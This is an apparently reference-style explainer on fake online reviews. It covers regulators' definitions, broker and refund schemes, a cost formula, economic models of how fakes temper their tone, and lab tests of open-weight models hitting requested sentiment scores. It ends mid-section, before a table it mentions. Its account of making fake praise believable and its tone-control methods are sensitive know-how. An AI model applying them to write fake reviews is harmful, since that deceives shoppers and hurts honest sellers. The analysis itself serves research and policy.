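# Fine-grained tone control in open models and the economics of review fraud

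## How fake reviews are bought, posted and filtered

An online review is a rating of a product, shop or service, usually with a few lines of text, by someone who appears to be a customer. Shoppers rely on reviews because they cannot handle the goods before buying. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a study of the Canadian market for fake reviews, cites surveys in which around 70% of consumers give reviews strong weight. *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work* (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021) notes that marketplaces also use ratings in their search rankings, so a better rating puts a product in front of more people. Sellers can buy fake reviews if they cannot earn a better rating or do not want to wait for one.

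Review fraud means posting or buying reviews that do not reflect a real customer's honest experience, to mislead buyers. These reviews may praise the seller's own products or criticise a competitor's. Astroturfing is the wider practice, common well beyond shopping, of making a paid or centrally organised campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of many people.

For most of the trade's history, a person had to write each fake review. Language models, programs that produce fluent prose on request, now write them in seconds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, cited such tools among its reasons for finding fake reviews widespread when it published its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). But someone still has to post each review under a plausible name and keep it from being removed.

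### What makes a review fake

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The definition depends on experience, not payment. Under the CMA's guidance on the current law, *Fake reviews* (2025), someone who received the product as a gift can write a genuine review, as can a guest who left a hotel early because they felt unsafe. A review is also not fake just because the trader dislikes it.

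The American rule covers reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. FTC staff have told businesses that this part of the rule does not cover a reviewer who only misstates an opinion, for instance by claiming to like a product they dislike. The CMA, by contrast, gives as an example of a fake a review stating that a product met expectations when it did not. The legal position of a lukewarm customer who posts a glowing review is therefore less clear in the United States than in Britain.

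An incentivised review is one whose writer received something for it, such as money, a voucher or a free product. Regulators in Britain and the US allow these reviews if they are honest and the business does not require them to be positive or negative, though the incentive should be visible to readers. Britain bans concealed incentives. The FTC bans rewards that depend on the review's sentiment, so offering a voucher for a five-star review breaks its rule even if the reviewer discloses the voucher. Which?, the British consumer organisation, classes reviews with undisclosed incentives as "misleading" and reserves "fake" for reviews not based on first-hand experience.

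An AI-written review is one whose text a model produced, and it may be honest or fake. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* mentions non-native English speakers who use AI tools to get their wording right.

If a hotel guest with little English notes her impressions in Polish and a model turns them into an English paragraph, her review is honest and therefore not fraudulent, but it may still break a site's rules. A senior executive at Yelp, the American review site for local businesses, told Localogy in *Yelp’s Trust & Safety Report Brings New Meaning* (2025) that "AI shouldn't be a shortcut for writing reviews". An interviewee in *Fake AI reviews are ruining Google*, a post on the marketing firm Whitespark's blog and not a strong source, described Amazon and Trustpilot as more permissive. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews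 in 2025, but that figure is a count of suspected machine-written text, not of fraud.

If a garage surveys its customers and sends the review link only to those who gave it top marks, every resulting review is genuine but the overall picture is skewed. The CMA treats this as cherry-picking, which can break the law. FTC staff say the rule does not specifically ban the practice but warn that it could violate the broader FTC Act.

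Lambency Detailing, a car-care business in Singapore, is a real example of the third case. It admitted to two years of fake five-star reviews on the motoring site Sgcarmart. According to *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), a release by the CCCS, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator, the investigation began when a customer found reviews under her name that she had not authorised. Seven more customers confirmed that the same had happened to them. The named reviewers were real customers, but AI wrote the reviews and the opinions in them were made up. That is review fraud on any definition, and a check that reviewers are real customers would not by itself have caught it.

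### One review, from order to screen

An Amazon seller who wants more five-star reviews usually starts with a broker, who sells fake reviews to businesses and recruits people or accounts to post them. Osborne describes brokers who openly solicit reviewers on social media, and specialised websites that coordinate individuals or bots. Proserpio and colleagues watched one such market for ten months, with a team of students who joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. Groups occasionally vanished, and near-identical ones replaced them almost at once.

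A recruit needs an account, which may be one created only to post fakes or one that a fraudster took over from someone else. An account with a history is worth more than a blank one, which is why fraudsters want Yelp's "Elite" badge, as ABC News reports. Reviews from blank accounts can be a sign of fraud. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a business with a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, where 91% of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else.

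The recruit then buys the lamp on Amazon with their own money, so the platform can mark the review as a verified purchase, which means that the reviewer's account bought the product. The mark is accurate but misleading, because the seller later refunds the recruit through PayPal for the price, taxes and fees, sometimes with a small commission. The recruit posts a five-star review, which they may write themselves or receive ready-made.

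The platform then filters the reviews. A detector is software that classifies reviews or accounts as fake, or text as machine-written, and one built for either task may be poor at the other. Better writing does not hide most of the signals that the CMA lists as useful. These include different reviewers who share an email or IP address, networks of accounts that review the same businesses, and a sudden spike of very positive or very negative reviews. Average review length is the closest to a textual signal on the list.

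Filters also flag honest reviews by mistake. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest or human-written items that it wrongly flags. The CMA warns that removing a genuine negative review may mislead shoppers as much as publishing a fake positive one. Yelp's software recommended about 78% of the roughly 21 million reviews that people contributed in 2024 and declined to recommend another 18%. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of that 18% were fake. Proserpio and colleagues could compare Amazon's filtering with known purchases of reviews, and they found that Amazon deleted around 40% of the fake reviews, on average more than 100 days after they appeared.

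Platforms' legal duty to act against fake reviews varies by country. British law requires anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fakes, whereas the US FTC's rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews.

If the lamp review gets past the filters, shoppers can read it on the product page. It also adds slightly to the star average and the review count, and it may be used in an AI-generated summary. Economists distinguish aware consumers, who allow for the possibility that a review is fake, from naive consumers, who take every review at face value. Even aware consumers may see only the star average and not the review itself.

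### Sites that ask for a purchase and sites that do not

The CMA describes a "closed" review system as one where only confirmed buyers or users can post. The site receives a feed of sales from the shop and emails each customer an invitation, so a seller who wants a fake review may also have to pay for the product. Other sites take reviews from almost anyone with an account. Trustpilot (2024) describes itself as "open to everybody", and Google Maps does not ask for a receipt. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that users left over a billion reviews on Google Maps in 2025.

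In September 2026, Singapore's regulator uncovered a supply chain built for posting fake reviews on open sites. According to the regulator, as reported in AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), a single provider supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated texts, reviewers recruited and paid through Telegram, and a dashboard for managing their ratings. The provider used AI to write the reviews but still paid people to post them. *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026), an investigation by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, found that two suppliers' customers included a law firm, a private investigator and a funeral home. These businesses could not sensibly reimburse a stranger for a real purchase, and open sites do not require one.

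Requiring reviewers to have bought the product shuts out people who received it as a gift, which is why the CMA tells publishers not to bar reviewers merely for not having bought it. The requirement also leaves the trader some control over who is invited to review, and the trader can stop and start invitations at will.

### Tone, and why a seller would want to set it

Many of the best-known language models run on their developers' computers, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and run and alter the model without the developer's supervision. Tone control means making such a model write at a chosen point on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The user can ask in words, retrain the model on examples, or use activation steering, which changes the model's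 internal signals as it writes to push the text towards a quality such as positive tone.

Here is the invented lamp at three strengths of praise:

- "Does the job. Bright enough to read by, though the arm is a bit stiff."
- "Really pleased with this. Good steady light, and the arm stays where I put it."
- "Absolutely love this lamp! Gorgeous light, and I've already ordered a second one."

A sentiment score is a number, often from -1 to +1, that a program assigns to the tone of a text. Calibration is how closely the measured tone follows the requested tone along the whole scale. A seller might request reviews that score +0.3, +0.6 and +0.9, and a perfectly calibrated model would return texts with exactly those scores. A model that returned +0.7, +0.8 and +0.9 would put the texts in the right order but be poorly calibrated, because the scores would rise by only 0.2 when the request rose by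 0.6. A seller who asked it for faint praise would get warm praise. Laboratory tests measure how close open models come to perfect calibration. The score is a program's estimate, and a text can match the requested score and still seem odd to a reader.

Sellers have a reason to avoid fake reviews that sound too enthusiastic. Singapore's regulator, quoted in Stomp's *Furniture shop gets warning after customers complain it used their initials*, advises shoppers to be wary of overly positive reviews and generic buzzwords. This advice isn't evidence of how shoppers behave, but a page of identical glowing reviews plainly invites suspicion, and the CMA lists a burst of them as a warning sign.

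Star averages, however, favor five-star reviews. The products in the Facebook groups had, on average, a rating of 4.4 from 183 reviews. If the lamp had those figures, one more five-star review would raise its average by about 0.003, while a believable four-star review would lower it by about 0.002. Reaching 4.5 would take 37 new five-star reviews. The seller therefore wants five stars every time but doesn't want every text to gush. A five-star rating above a complaint about a stiff arm looks wrong to readers, and software can easily compare the two. Fine control of tone is valuable because it helps keep praise believable but strong enough to match the rating.

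### What a fake review costs

A fake review that stays up costs the business that orders it roughly (T + A + P + W) / (1 − R) + L. Of these six terms, a cheap model directly lowers only T.

- Text (T): the writing, whether a person or a model does it.
- Account (A): creating, buying or taking over a profile, spread over the reviews it posts before the platform closes it.
- Purchase (P): the goods, delivery, taxes and platform fees where a review needs a sale behind it. The price itself mostly returns to the seller. On open sites this item is zero.
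- Poster's pay (W): the recruit's commission and the broker's margin.
- Removals (R): the share of reviews that the platform blocks or deletes. At Amazon's 40%, a seller pays for five reviews to keep three, although a review that stood for 100 days has already done some of its work. Platforms can also put a warning on a trader's page or strip all its reviews, honest ones included.
- Legal risk (L): the chance of a penalty times its size. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) cites civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, for businesses and brokers but not for ordinary consumers. In Britain fines can reach 10% of global turnover, according to Taylor Wessing's *The CMA steps up its fight against fake reviews* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The penalty can also be embarrassment: 45 of the Singapore provider's clients must apologise in public, as CNA's *Around 100 businesses caught buying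 fake reviews in largest probe* (2026) reports.

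## What economic models predict when fake reviews become cheaper and better aimed

Whether a fake review is worth buying depends on what it costs and how many extra sales it brings. Those sales depend on how much shoppers trust the review, and shoppers trust each review less when they expect more fakes. Economists have modelled this feedback since at least 2006. Most of their models predate cheap machine-written text, but they include the cost of a fake, its tone or both, so they can be used to predict what happens when either changes.

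### One reviewer and one shopper

*Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) models a single reviewer and a single shopper. A product, such as a lamp, has a quality between 0 and 1 that the shopper cannot see. She reads one review, a message m, also between 0 and 1, meaning "this lamp is of quality m". She knows what her alternative, such as another lamp or keeping her money, is worth to her, and she buys the lamp if she expects it to be at least as good.

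The reviewer is fake with probability b. An honest reviewer knows the lamp's quality and reports it exactly. A fake reviewer doesn't know the quality, wants only to cause a sale, and can send any message at no cost.

The shopper is naive with probability n. A naive shopper who reads 0.9 believes 0.9. An aware shopper asks how likely it is that a message of 0.9 came from a fake reviewer. A fake message carries no information about this lamp, so to the extent that she suspects one, she falls back on the average quality of such products. Her estimate is:

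(chance that m is fake) × (average quality) + (chance that m is honest) × m

If average quality is 0.5 and half of all reviews at 0.9 are fake, she puts the lamp at 0.7.

Knapp also assumes that the alternative is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. The chance of a purchase then equals the shopper's estimate of the lamp's value. If she estimates 0.7, she buys the lamp 70% of the time, because 70% of possible alternatives are worth less.

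### Why fake reviewers hold back

Suppose every fake reviewer wrote a perfect 1. Honest reviewers almost never write exactly 1, because almost no lamp is exactly perfect, so an aware shopper would ignore a 1 as fake. A fake reviewer who wrote 0.98 would fool her. As other fake reviewers did the same, she would start to doubt 0.98 too, and some of them would move lower again.

The movement stops when no message sells better than the ones fake reviewers already use. Knapp proves that there is exactly one such equilibrium. In it, fake reviews cover every message from a threshold c up to 1, and the ratio of fake to honest reviews rises with the message. Higher messages impress naive shoppers more, but aware shoppers discount them more heavily, and the two effects cancel out. Every fake therefore produces the same average estimate, c. Nobody fakes a review below c, so shoppers can fully trust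 reviews in that range.

So both moderate and extravagant praise may be fake. A fake reviewer in this equilibrium will often "temper its tone and even highlight minor flaws", much like the lamp review that mentioned a stiff arm. Tone control has value in the model because a writer whose reviews all come out glowing can't do this.

Knapp extends the result to fake complaints. Reviewers who want to hurt a competitor's product spread their messages from 0 up to a lower threshold, and they have the same reason to sound measured. The two kinds of fake reviewer never use the same messages, so a change in one group's tactics does not affect the other's.

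### What one fake is worth

The figures in this part are this reference's own calculation from Knapp's equations. They assume that honest reviews are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the shopper reads one review, and at first that all shoppers are aware. The equilibrium condition then becomes:

b / (1 − b) = (1 − c)² / (2(c − 0.5))

Rearranged, it becomes b(c − 0.5) = (1 − b)(1 − c)² / 2. The left side is the sales that fakes gain. The right side is the sales that good products with honest reviews lose because shoppers doubt those reviews. Because aware shoppers are right on average, all the sales that fakes gain come from honest sellers of good products.

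The threshold is c = 1/(1 + √b). If 10% of reviewers are fake (b = 0.1), c is about 0.76. Without any review the shopper would buy half the time, so each fake raises the chance of a purchase by about 0.26. If 30% are fake, c falls to about 0.65 and each fake adds only about 0.15. The chance that a perfect 1 is fake is 48% in the first case and 71% in the second.

Now suppose the writer cannot control tone, and every fake lands in the top tenth of the scale, between 0.9 and 1. Aware shoppers then doubt only the reviews in that band. Each fake adds about 0.21 on average when 10% are fake, and about 0.09 when 30% are. A well-aimed fake therefore adds about a fifth more than a crude one in the first case and about 70% more in the second. Aim matters more when fakes are common because shoppers are more suspicious of the top band.

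Naive shoppers change this a good deal. If half of shoppers are naive and 10% of reviewers are fake, c rises to about 0.84 and each fake adds 0.34. A crude fake adds almost as much, 0.33, because the naive half find the most extravagant praise the most convincing.

| Share of fakes | Shoppers | Gain per fake with tone control | Gain per fake, top tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all aware | 0.26 | 0.21 |
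| 30% | all aware | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 10% | half naive | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 30% | half naive | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Tone control is therefore worth having mainly on sites whose readers are already suspicious.

### What happens to volume when anyone can order fakes

Knapp treats the share of fake reviews as fixed. In this reference's own extension, the share adjusts because sellers keep ordering fakes until the last one earns only as much as it costs.

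A fake review breaks even when it raises each reader's chance of buying by its full cost divided by the profit at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fake lamp review costs $14.60, including the account, the poster's pay and the losses to removal. If ten shoppers read it and decide by it, and each sale earns the seller $10, the profit at stake is $100. The review must then raise the chance of a purchase by at least 14.6 percentage points to cover its cost.

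If all shoppers are aware, the share of fakes settles at about 17% when fakes can land only in the top tenth, and at 30% with full tone control. If k is the cost in these units, the share is (0.45 − k)/(0.45 + 9k) without tone control and ((0.5 − k)/(0.5 + k))² with it.

| Full cost of one fake | Share of fakes, top tenth only | Share of fakes with tone control |
|---|---|---|
| $30.00 | 5% | 6% |
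| $20.00 | 11% | 18% |
| $14.60 | 17% | 30% |
| $10.00 | 26% | 44% |
| $5.00 | 44% | 67% |

Cheaper text probably moves a seller only slightly down this table. If $1 of the $14.60 was the writer's fee and a model cuts it to nearly nothing, the share of fakes rises from 30% to about 33% with tone control, and from 17% to about 19% without it. A much larger increase would require cheaper accounts, cheaper posters or weaker filters.

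The jump from 17% to 30% compares a crude writer with a skilled one, so it applies to suppliers who used to rely on templates or on models that wrote gushing reviews whatever the request. A broker who employs competent writers can already get measured praise, so a well-calibrated model saves that broker only the writers' fee.

Tone control hurts shoppers in this example. Reading a review helps a shopper choose between the lamp and her alternative. At a cost of $14.60, an aware shopper loses about 31% of the benefit she would get if every review were honest, and tone control raises that loss to about 50%. For a lone naive shopper among aware ones, the loss rises from about 59% to about 85%. Each well-aimed fake misleads the naive shopper less than a crude one does, because it exaggerates less, but there are so many more fakes that she ends up worse off.

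### Assumptions that carry the numbers

Honest reviews rarely spread evenly over a scale. If they lean towards praise, crude fakes blend in with more honest reviews at the top, and tone control is worth less. Suppose honest reviews become more common in proportion to their score, so that the average product rates 0.67. With 10% fakes and shoppers who are aware of them, a well-aimed fake adds 0.19 and a crude one 0.18. With 30% fakes, they add 0.11 and 0.09. A supplier therefore loses little by using crude, delighted fakes when most honest customers are delighted.

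When honest top marks are rare instead, a measured tone does not always regain its value. In one of Knapp's examples, honest reviews dwindle to none at the top of the scale. If there are too many fakes and too many naive shoppers, the moderate part of the scale can't absorb all the fakes, and the rest pile up at exactly 1. With half of shoppers naive, this happens once the share of fakes passes about 18%.

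The coarseness of the scale also matters. In another of Knapp's examples, quality takes only five values, like a star rating, and fake reviewers use only the top two. Choosing between four and five stars takes no skill. If shoppers look only at the stars, control over wording adds nothing to the persuasion that Knapp models, though it may still help a review look plausible to anyone who reads it.

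The model assumes that aware shoppers know how common fake reviews are, but real shoppers find out slowly, if at all. If cheap text doubled the number of fakes in a month and shoppers took a year to become suspicious enough, each fake would earn more in the meantime than the tables show, and sellers would order more of them.

Shoppers also usually read several reviews. Knapp's extension to this case makes the strong extra assumptions that naive shoppers who see disagreement believe the lowest review, that aware shoppers refuse to buy when they see a combination that should never occur, and that fake reviewers coordinate by observing the product's true quality. An equilibrium like the single-review one then exists, with sceptical aware shoppers and equally persuasive fakes above a threshold. Many other equilibria also exist, including one in which fake reviewers tell the truth. The single-review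 figures are best read as a guide to direction and rough size.

The free-entry calculation assumes that the platform's behaviour stays fixed. If the platform filtered harder as fakes multiplied, the higher removal rate would raise the cost of each fake and slow the movement down the table.

### What awareness campaigns do

A campaign that teaches shoppers about fake reviews lowers n, the share of shoppers who are naive. Knapp shows that fake reviewers respond by becoming more moderate, because more of the shoppers they need to persuade are sceptical. In the example with 10% fakes, lowering n from one half to zero lowers the threshold from 0.84 to 0.76.

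The people the campaign reaches gain because they stop taking fakes at face value. Those who remain naive also gain, because the fakes they believe exaggerate less. Shoppers who were already aware lose, because fakes now overlap with more of the honest reviews. This leaves them with fewer messages they can trust completely and less difference between fake and real reviews.

Knapp proves that the total effect is positive when almost everyone is naive and when almost nobody is. Knapp tested the cases in between numerically, and total benefit rose for every distribution of quality tried. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a consistent result from a real intervention, in which an educational message cut the harm from fake reviews by 44%.

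Campaigns that warn people against gushing reviews work less well when suppliers of fake reviews can control tone. In the worked example with 10% fakes, when readers go from half naive to all aware, the value of a crude fake falls by more than a third, from 0.33 to 0.21, while the value of a well-aimed fake falls by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26. With 30% fakes, the reductions are about two thirds and about half.

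Knapp doubts that the market would run these campaigns unprompted. Shoppers who already know about fakes are better off if others stay ignorant. Platforms earn money from sales and have little reason to advertise the problem. An honest seller who accuses rivals of faking cannot prove that its own reviews are real. Knapp therefore wants policymakers to take the lead, for example by requiring platforms to display information about the reliability of reviews at the top of the page.

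Amazon's verified-purchase mark may have unintentionally worked as an awareness campaign, because marking some reviews as checked suggests that others are not. If so, the model predicts that reviews became less positive after Amazon introduced the mark. Knapp could not test this because the timing of the rollout is unclear.

### Why honest reviewers might understate

The results so far assume that honest reviewers report exactly what they found. Knapp finds that when some of them instead choose their words to help shoppers as much as possible, they no longer tell the whole truth about very good products.

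Suppose again that 10% of reviews are fake and half of shoppers are naive, and that a lamp's true quality is 0.95. If the reviewer writes 0.95, naive shoppers believe it, but aware shoppers suspect a fake and estimate the lamp's quality at about 0.73. An aware shopper whose alternative is worth 0.8 therefore passes up the better lamp and loses 0.15. If the reviewer writes 0.84 instead, that shopper believes it and buys the lamp.

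The understatement harms some naive shoppers. For example, a naive shopper whose alternative is worth 0.9 now wrongly turns the lamp down and loses 0.05. But averaged over all possible alternatives, aware shoppers gain three times as much as naive shoppers lose. Knapp proves that some understatement is worthwhile whenever any shoppers are naive. In the equilibrium, these helpful reviewers tell the truth below the threshold and write exactly c for anything better.

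Fake reviewers notice that c has become a credible score and use it more often. If every honest reviewer stops at c, nobody writes anything above it, and the extravagant reviews that mislead naive shoppers disappear. The outcome is the same as if every shopper were aware. An awareness campaign could therefore succeed by reaching the people who write reviews, even if it never reaches the most naive shoppers.

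This result holds only if n is below (1 − √b)/(1 + √b). With 10% fakes, the limit is about 52% naive shoppers, and with 30% fakes it drops to about 29%. As fakes become cheaper and more common, a platform can therefore rely less on helpful reviewers to protect naive shoppers.

Real customers may not think like this. A hotel guest who loved her stay would have to hold back her praise because she expects strangers to distrust it. Some guests may well do this because they have noticed that glowing reviews look suspicious, but few are likely to calculate the optimal score.

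### Learning from a stream of reviews

*Fake Reviews* (Glazer, Herrera and Perry, 2020) reached a similar equilibrium earlier, in a model without naive shoppers. The product is either good or bad. An honest reviewer gets an imperfect impression of it, between 0 and 1, and reports it. A fake reviewer again spreads messages over the top part of that scale, so that all of them are equally persuasive. In the paper's numerical example, three quarters of reviewers are honest, fake reviews occupy the top third of the scale, and one fake review raises a shopper's belief that the product is good from 50% to 67%.

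They also find that the fake reviewer's best strategy does not depend on what shoppers already believe, so the same tone is best for a product's first review and its two-hundredth. This makes it easy to extend the model to many reviewers who post one after another, some to praise and some to attack. As long as there is some chance that the reviewer is honest, each review still moves shoppers' beliefs towards the truth on average, but more slowly than it would without fakes.

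This model has no costs, so it can represent cheaper fakes only as a larger share of reviews being fake. Shoppers then learn less from each review. Each fake also persuades them less, but that does not make up for the lost information.

Glazer, Herrera and Perry prove a result that matters to platforms worried about tone. In their model, any policy of deleting extreme reviews or merging them into broader categories leaves shoppers worse off than publishing every review. Fake reviewers adapt to the rule, while honest reviewers with something extreme to report can no longer say so.

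In their model, however, the platform sees only a review's message, while real platforms can also consider the account behind it. The result is an argument against policing enthusiastic reviews, but it has little bearing on filters that look at who is posting.

Their result on honest reviewers differs from Knapp's. Understatement is worthwhile only if some readers are naive; otherwise, the best outcome for readers is the one in which honest reviewers tell the truth.

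They do not work out how many fakes a business would choose to buy, but suggest that their model could serve as the second stage of one that does. The free-entry calculation above is a simple version of the first stage, built on Knapp's model.

### Which sellers fake more

If the sellers of the best products bought the most fake reviews, a boosted rating could still guide shoppers to good products. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) shows that fake reviews make a forum more informative if every firm's manipulation increases with its true quality, and less informative if it decreases with quality.

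Which of these holds depends on whether one more fake review is worth more, net of its cost, to a good firm than to a bad one. Formally, it is worth more to the good firm if the payoff is supermodular in quality and manipulation. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, explain this condition as demand rising more and more steeply with ratings. They think this is plausible because ratings affect where a product appears in search results.

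Cheaper text probably doesn't change whether good or bad sellers gain more from fake reviews. If a language model saves every seller the same amount per review, the difference between what a fake is worth to a good seller and to a bad one stays the same. Both may order more fakes.

In the model from *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006), sellers of worse products do more of the promoting.

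Dellarocas also describes a "rat race" in which all firms pay for fake reviews without gaining an advantage. Shoppers expect manipulation and mark ratings down accordingly, so a firm that abstains looks worse than it is. When honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality would be better off if nobody could manipulate reviews.

According to Dellarocas, filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce this waste. By the same reasoning, technology that makes fakes cheaper could increase it, though each fake would also waste less money. As the volume of honest reviews grows, firms have more to gain from better filters than shoppers do.

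### When the price of the product sets the cost of the fake

The model in *Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2023) comes closest to the refund trade on Amazon. A seller chooses at every moment how many fake reviews to buy, and its rating combines old and new reviews. For each fake review, the seller refunds the recruit's purchase but receives only the price minus the platform's commission. At a 15% commission, each fake review of a $30 lamp costs the seller $4.50 in fees, rising to $9 if a better rating lets the seller charge $60.

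In Yasui's model, the seller pays a commission and a second cost, for finding recruits and risking detection, that grows with the square of the number of fakes. The model has no separate cost for writing the reviews, so a cheap language model could at most reduce the second cost and would not change the commission.

Fakes cost more when a product's price is higher, so highly rated sellers, who charge more, buy fewer of them, and sellers whose ratings have slipped buy more. Between two sellers with the same rating, though, the one with the better product buys more. Its rating is likely to rise anyway, and Yasui shows that a boost today is worth most to a seller whose rating will be high tomorrow, because that seller will then save money by buying fewer fakes.

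A rational shopper can therefore learn from a boosted rating, sometimes more than from a rating without fakes. The platform's filter, its commission and the cost of finding recruits affect how informative the rating is through a single ratio: the share of fakes that gets through, times the commission rate, divided by the cost of finding recruits. When that ratio is high enough, the rating is more informative than it would be without fakes. At lower values it can be more or less informative, depending on how quickly new reviews replace old ones in the rating. Cheaper recruits and a laxer filter both raise the ratio, so they have the same effect on a rational shopper, which may be good or bad.

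Naive shoppers overestimate the product. Stricter filtering generally reduces their error, at least for reasonable values of the model's parameters, but it may make the rating less informative for rational shoppers, so the platform has to choose between the two groups. Yasui also finds that a platform with fake reviews should give old reviews more weight than it otherwise would, because fakes make ratings recover from bad news too quickly.

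The benefit to rational shoppers depends on the commission. As the commission rate approaches zero, good and bad sellers buy the same number of fakes, and a rational shopper subtracts the boost and learns exactly what she would have learned without it. An open site such as Google Maps is close to this case. The law firm and the funeral home among the Singapore suppliers' customers paid no commission on their fakes, so Yasui's reason for good businesses to fake more does not apply to them, but their naive customers are still misled.

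In Saraiva's (2019) *On incentives to manipulate online ratings*, sellers also adjust their manipulation effort over time. Gandhi and colleagues list Saraiva's 2020 working paper, along with those of Yasui and of Glazer, Herrera and Perry, among theoretical work finding that fake reviews may benefit consumers. That overstates the case for Glazer, Herrera and Perry, because fake reviews always slow learning in their model.

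Gandhi and colleagues point out that these models assume shoppers forecast sellers' behaviour correctly. In their own model, shoppers may trust ratings too much or too little, and prices can move. Too much trust leads people to buy worse products, while too little makes it harder for good products to stand out, which can push prices down. Using Amazon data, they estimate a net loss to shoppers of about 1% of the median purchase price.

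## Laboratory tests of how exactly open models can hit a requested tone

Fake reviewers in Knapp's model can set a review's tone anywhere on the scale. Researchers test whether an open-weight model can do the same by asking it for text with a given tone score, scoring the result and comparing the two scores. Most of these tests date from 2026 and use small models and short texts. They are relevant to the cost of a fake review's text, which is one part of the review's total cost, and to whether the text matches the star rating.

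### Four ways to set the tone

The simplest way to request an exact tone is to put a number, such as +0.6, in the prompt. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model must interpret the number using what it learned in training. The method works both on open models and on models that run on their developers' servers. Its weakness, according to *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023), is that ordinary language is a vague way to specify how much of a quality a text should have.

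Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on chosen examples. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on text that carried control codes for style and content, so that a user could later call up a style by its code. Sentiment tokens are a finer version of the same idea. A program gives each sentence in the training text a sentiment score v between -1 and +1, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and puts a marker for that value in front of the sentence:

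s = 0.1 × round(v / 0.1)

The model then learns P(next word | surrounding text, s), the probability of each word given the surrounding text and the marker s. To get a sentence at +0.6, the user supplies that marker and the model fills in the words.

Activation steering leaves the parameters alone and works on the model's internal state, which at each word is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers run positive and negative examples through the model, average the states for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. They then add a multiple of it:

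h′ = h + α × v, where v = mean(h for positive text) − mean(h for negative text)

A positive α pushes the text towards praise and a negative one towards complaint, but α is not a sentiment score. To get a score of +0.6, someone has to find the α that produces it, and that α may change with the model, the language and the sentence.

The fourth method acts at the last step. Before choosing a word, a model gives every word w in its vocabulary a score z(w) and turns the scores into probabilities. Output-level control adds a fixed bonus δ to the scores of favoured words:

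P(w) = exp(z′(w)) / Σ exp(z′(u)), where z′(w) = z(w) + δ for favoured words and z(w) for the rest

If "great" and "fine" were equally likely, a bonus of 1 on "great" would make it about 2.7 times as likely as "fine". An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, pick the favoured words by counting which ones occur unusually often in text with the desired quality. They boost only words that the model already considered plausible at that point, which helps keep the sentence fluent. Older versions use a second model that estimates how well a text shows a quality a, and weight the first model's choices by it:

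P(text | a) ∝ P(text) × P(a | text)^λ

Raising λ strengthens the effect.

### How researchers measure a miss

The average error is the mean distance between the requested score and the measured one. Correlation measures how closely the two rise together in a straight line, whatever the slope, so a model can have a high correlation and still miss the requested scores. The poorly calibrated model in the earlier example, which answered requests for +0.3, +0.6 and +0.9 with +0.7, +0.8 and +0.9, has a perfect correlation of 1 but an average error of 0.2.

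In 2024 Zhou, Yao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, proposed separate measures for the range of intensities that a model can reach, its calibration and its consistency. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, reduce calibration to one number, the gain, which is the slope of the line relating the measured tone a to the requested tone t:

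gain = Σ(t − t̄)(a − ā) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The bars mark averages. The gain is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, 0 for a model that ignores the request, and one third for the model in the example.

Kim and Khalid trained Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, to write at a requested pleasantness. For each prompt, the untrained model drafted several replies, a scoring program rated them, and training taught the model to prefer whichever came closer to the target. After training, pleasantness nearly always shifted in the requested direction (correlation 0.94) but rarely far enough (gain 0.26). When they asked for +1, the replies scored about +0.19.

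They trace this to the drafts. Even when the target was extreme, the most extreme draft for a prompt averaged only about 0.22 from neutral, so training had no strongly toned replies to reward. Spreading the targets evenly and drafting more, and more varied, replies raised the gain to 0.40, and to 0.44 on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one matched pair of replies to news of an autism breakthrough, the first model wrote "a very encouraging development" and the improved one wrote "thrilled".

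The scoring program may account for part of this shortfall. Kim and Khalid trained it on EmoBank, a collection of sentences that people had rated for emotion, most of them near neutral, so it may give too few extreme scores. Another scorer gave the same result, but Kim and Khalid used no other corpus, so the second scorer probably has the same bias.

### SENSESHIFT

The test closest to review writing is in *SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, August 2026). They used Yelp reviews and short children's-style stories, and held back 2,000 of each for testing. For each text, they picked a sentence at random, drew a random target tone between -1 and +1 in steps of 0.1, and had a model replace the sentence with one that matched the target and still fitted the surrounding text. The test therefore measures control over one sentence in an existing text, not over a whole review.

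The paper's own model, also called SENSESHIFT, reads the text on both sides of a gap and fills the gap one word at a time, whereas chatbots write from left to right and see only what came before. Each sentence carries its sentiment token. The larger version has 395 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as the largest model in the comparison.

VADER, a program that adds up listed ratings for emotional words and adjusts for things like negation, scored every sentence. Accuracy is the share of sentences that landed in the right one of three classes, with scores from -0.2 to +0.2 counted as neutral. The trained and steered models in the table learned from the same kind of text they were tested on.

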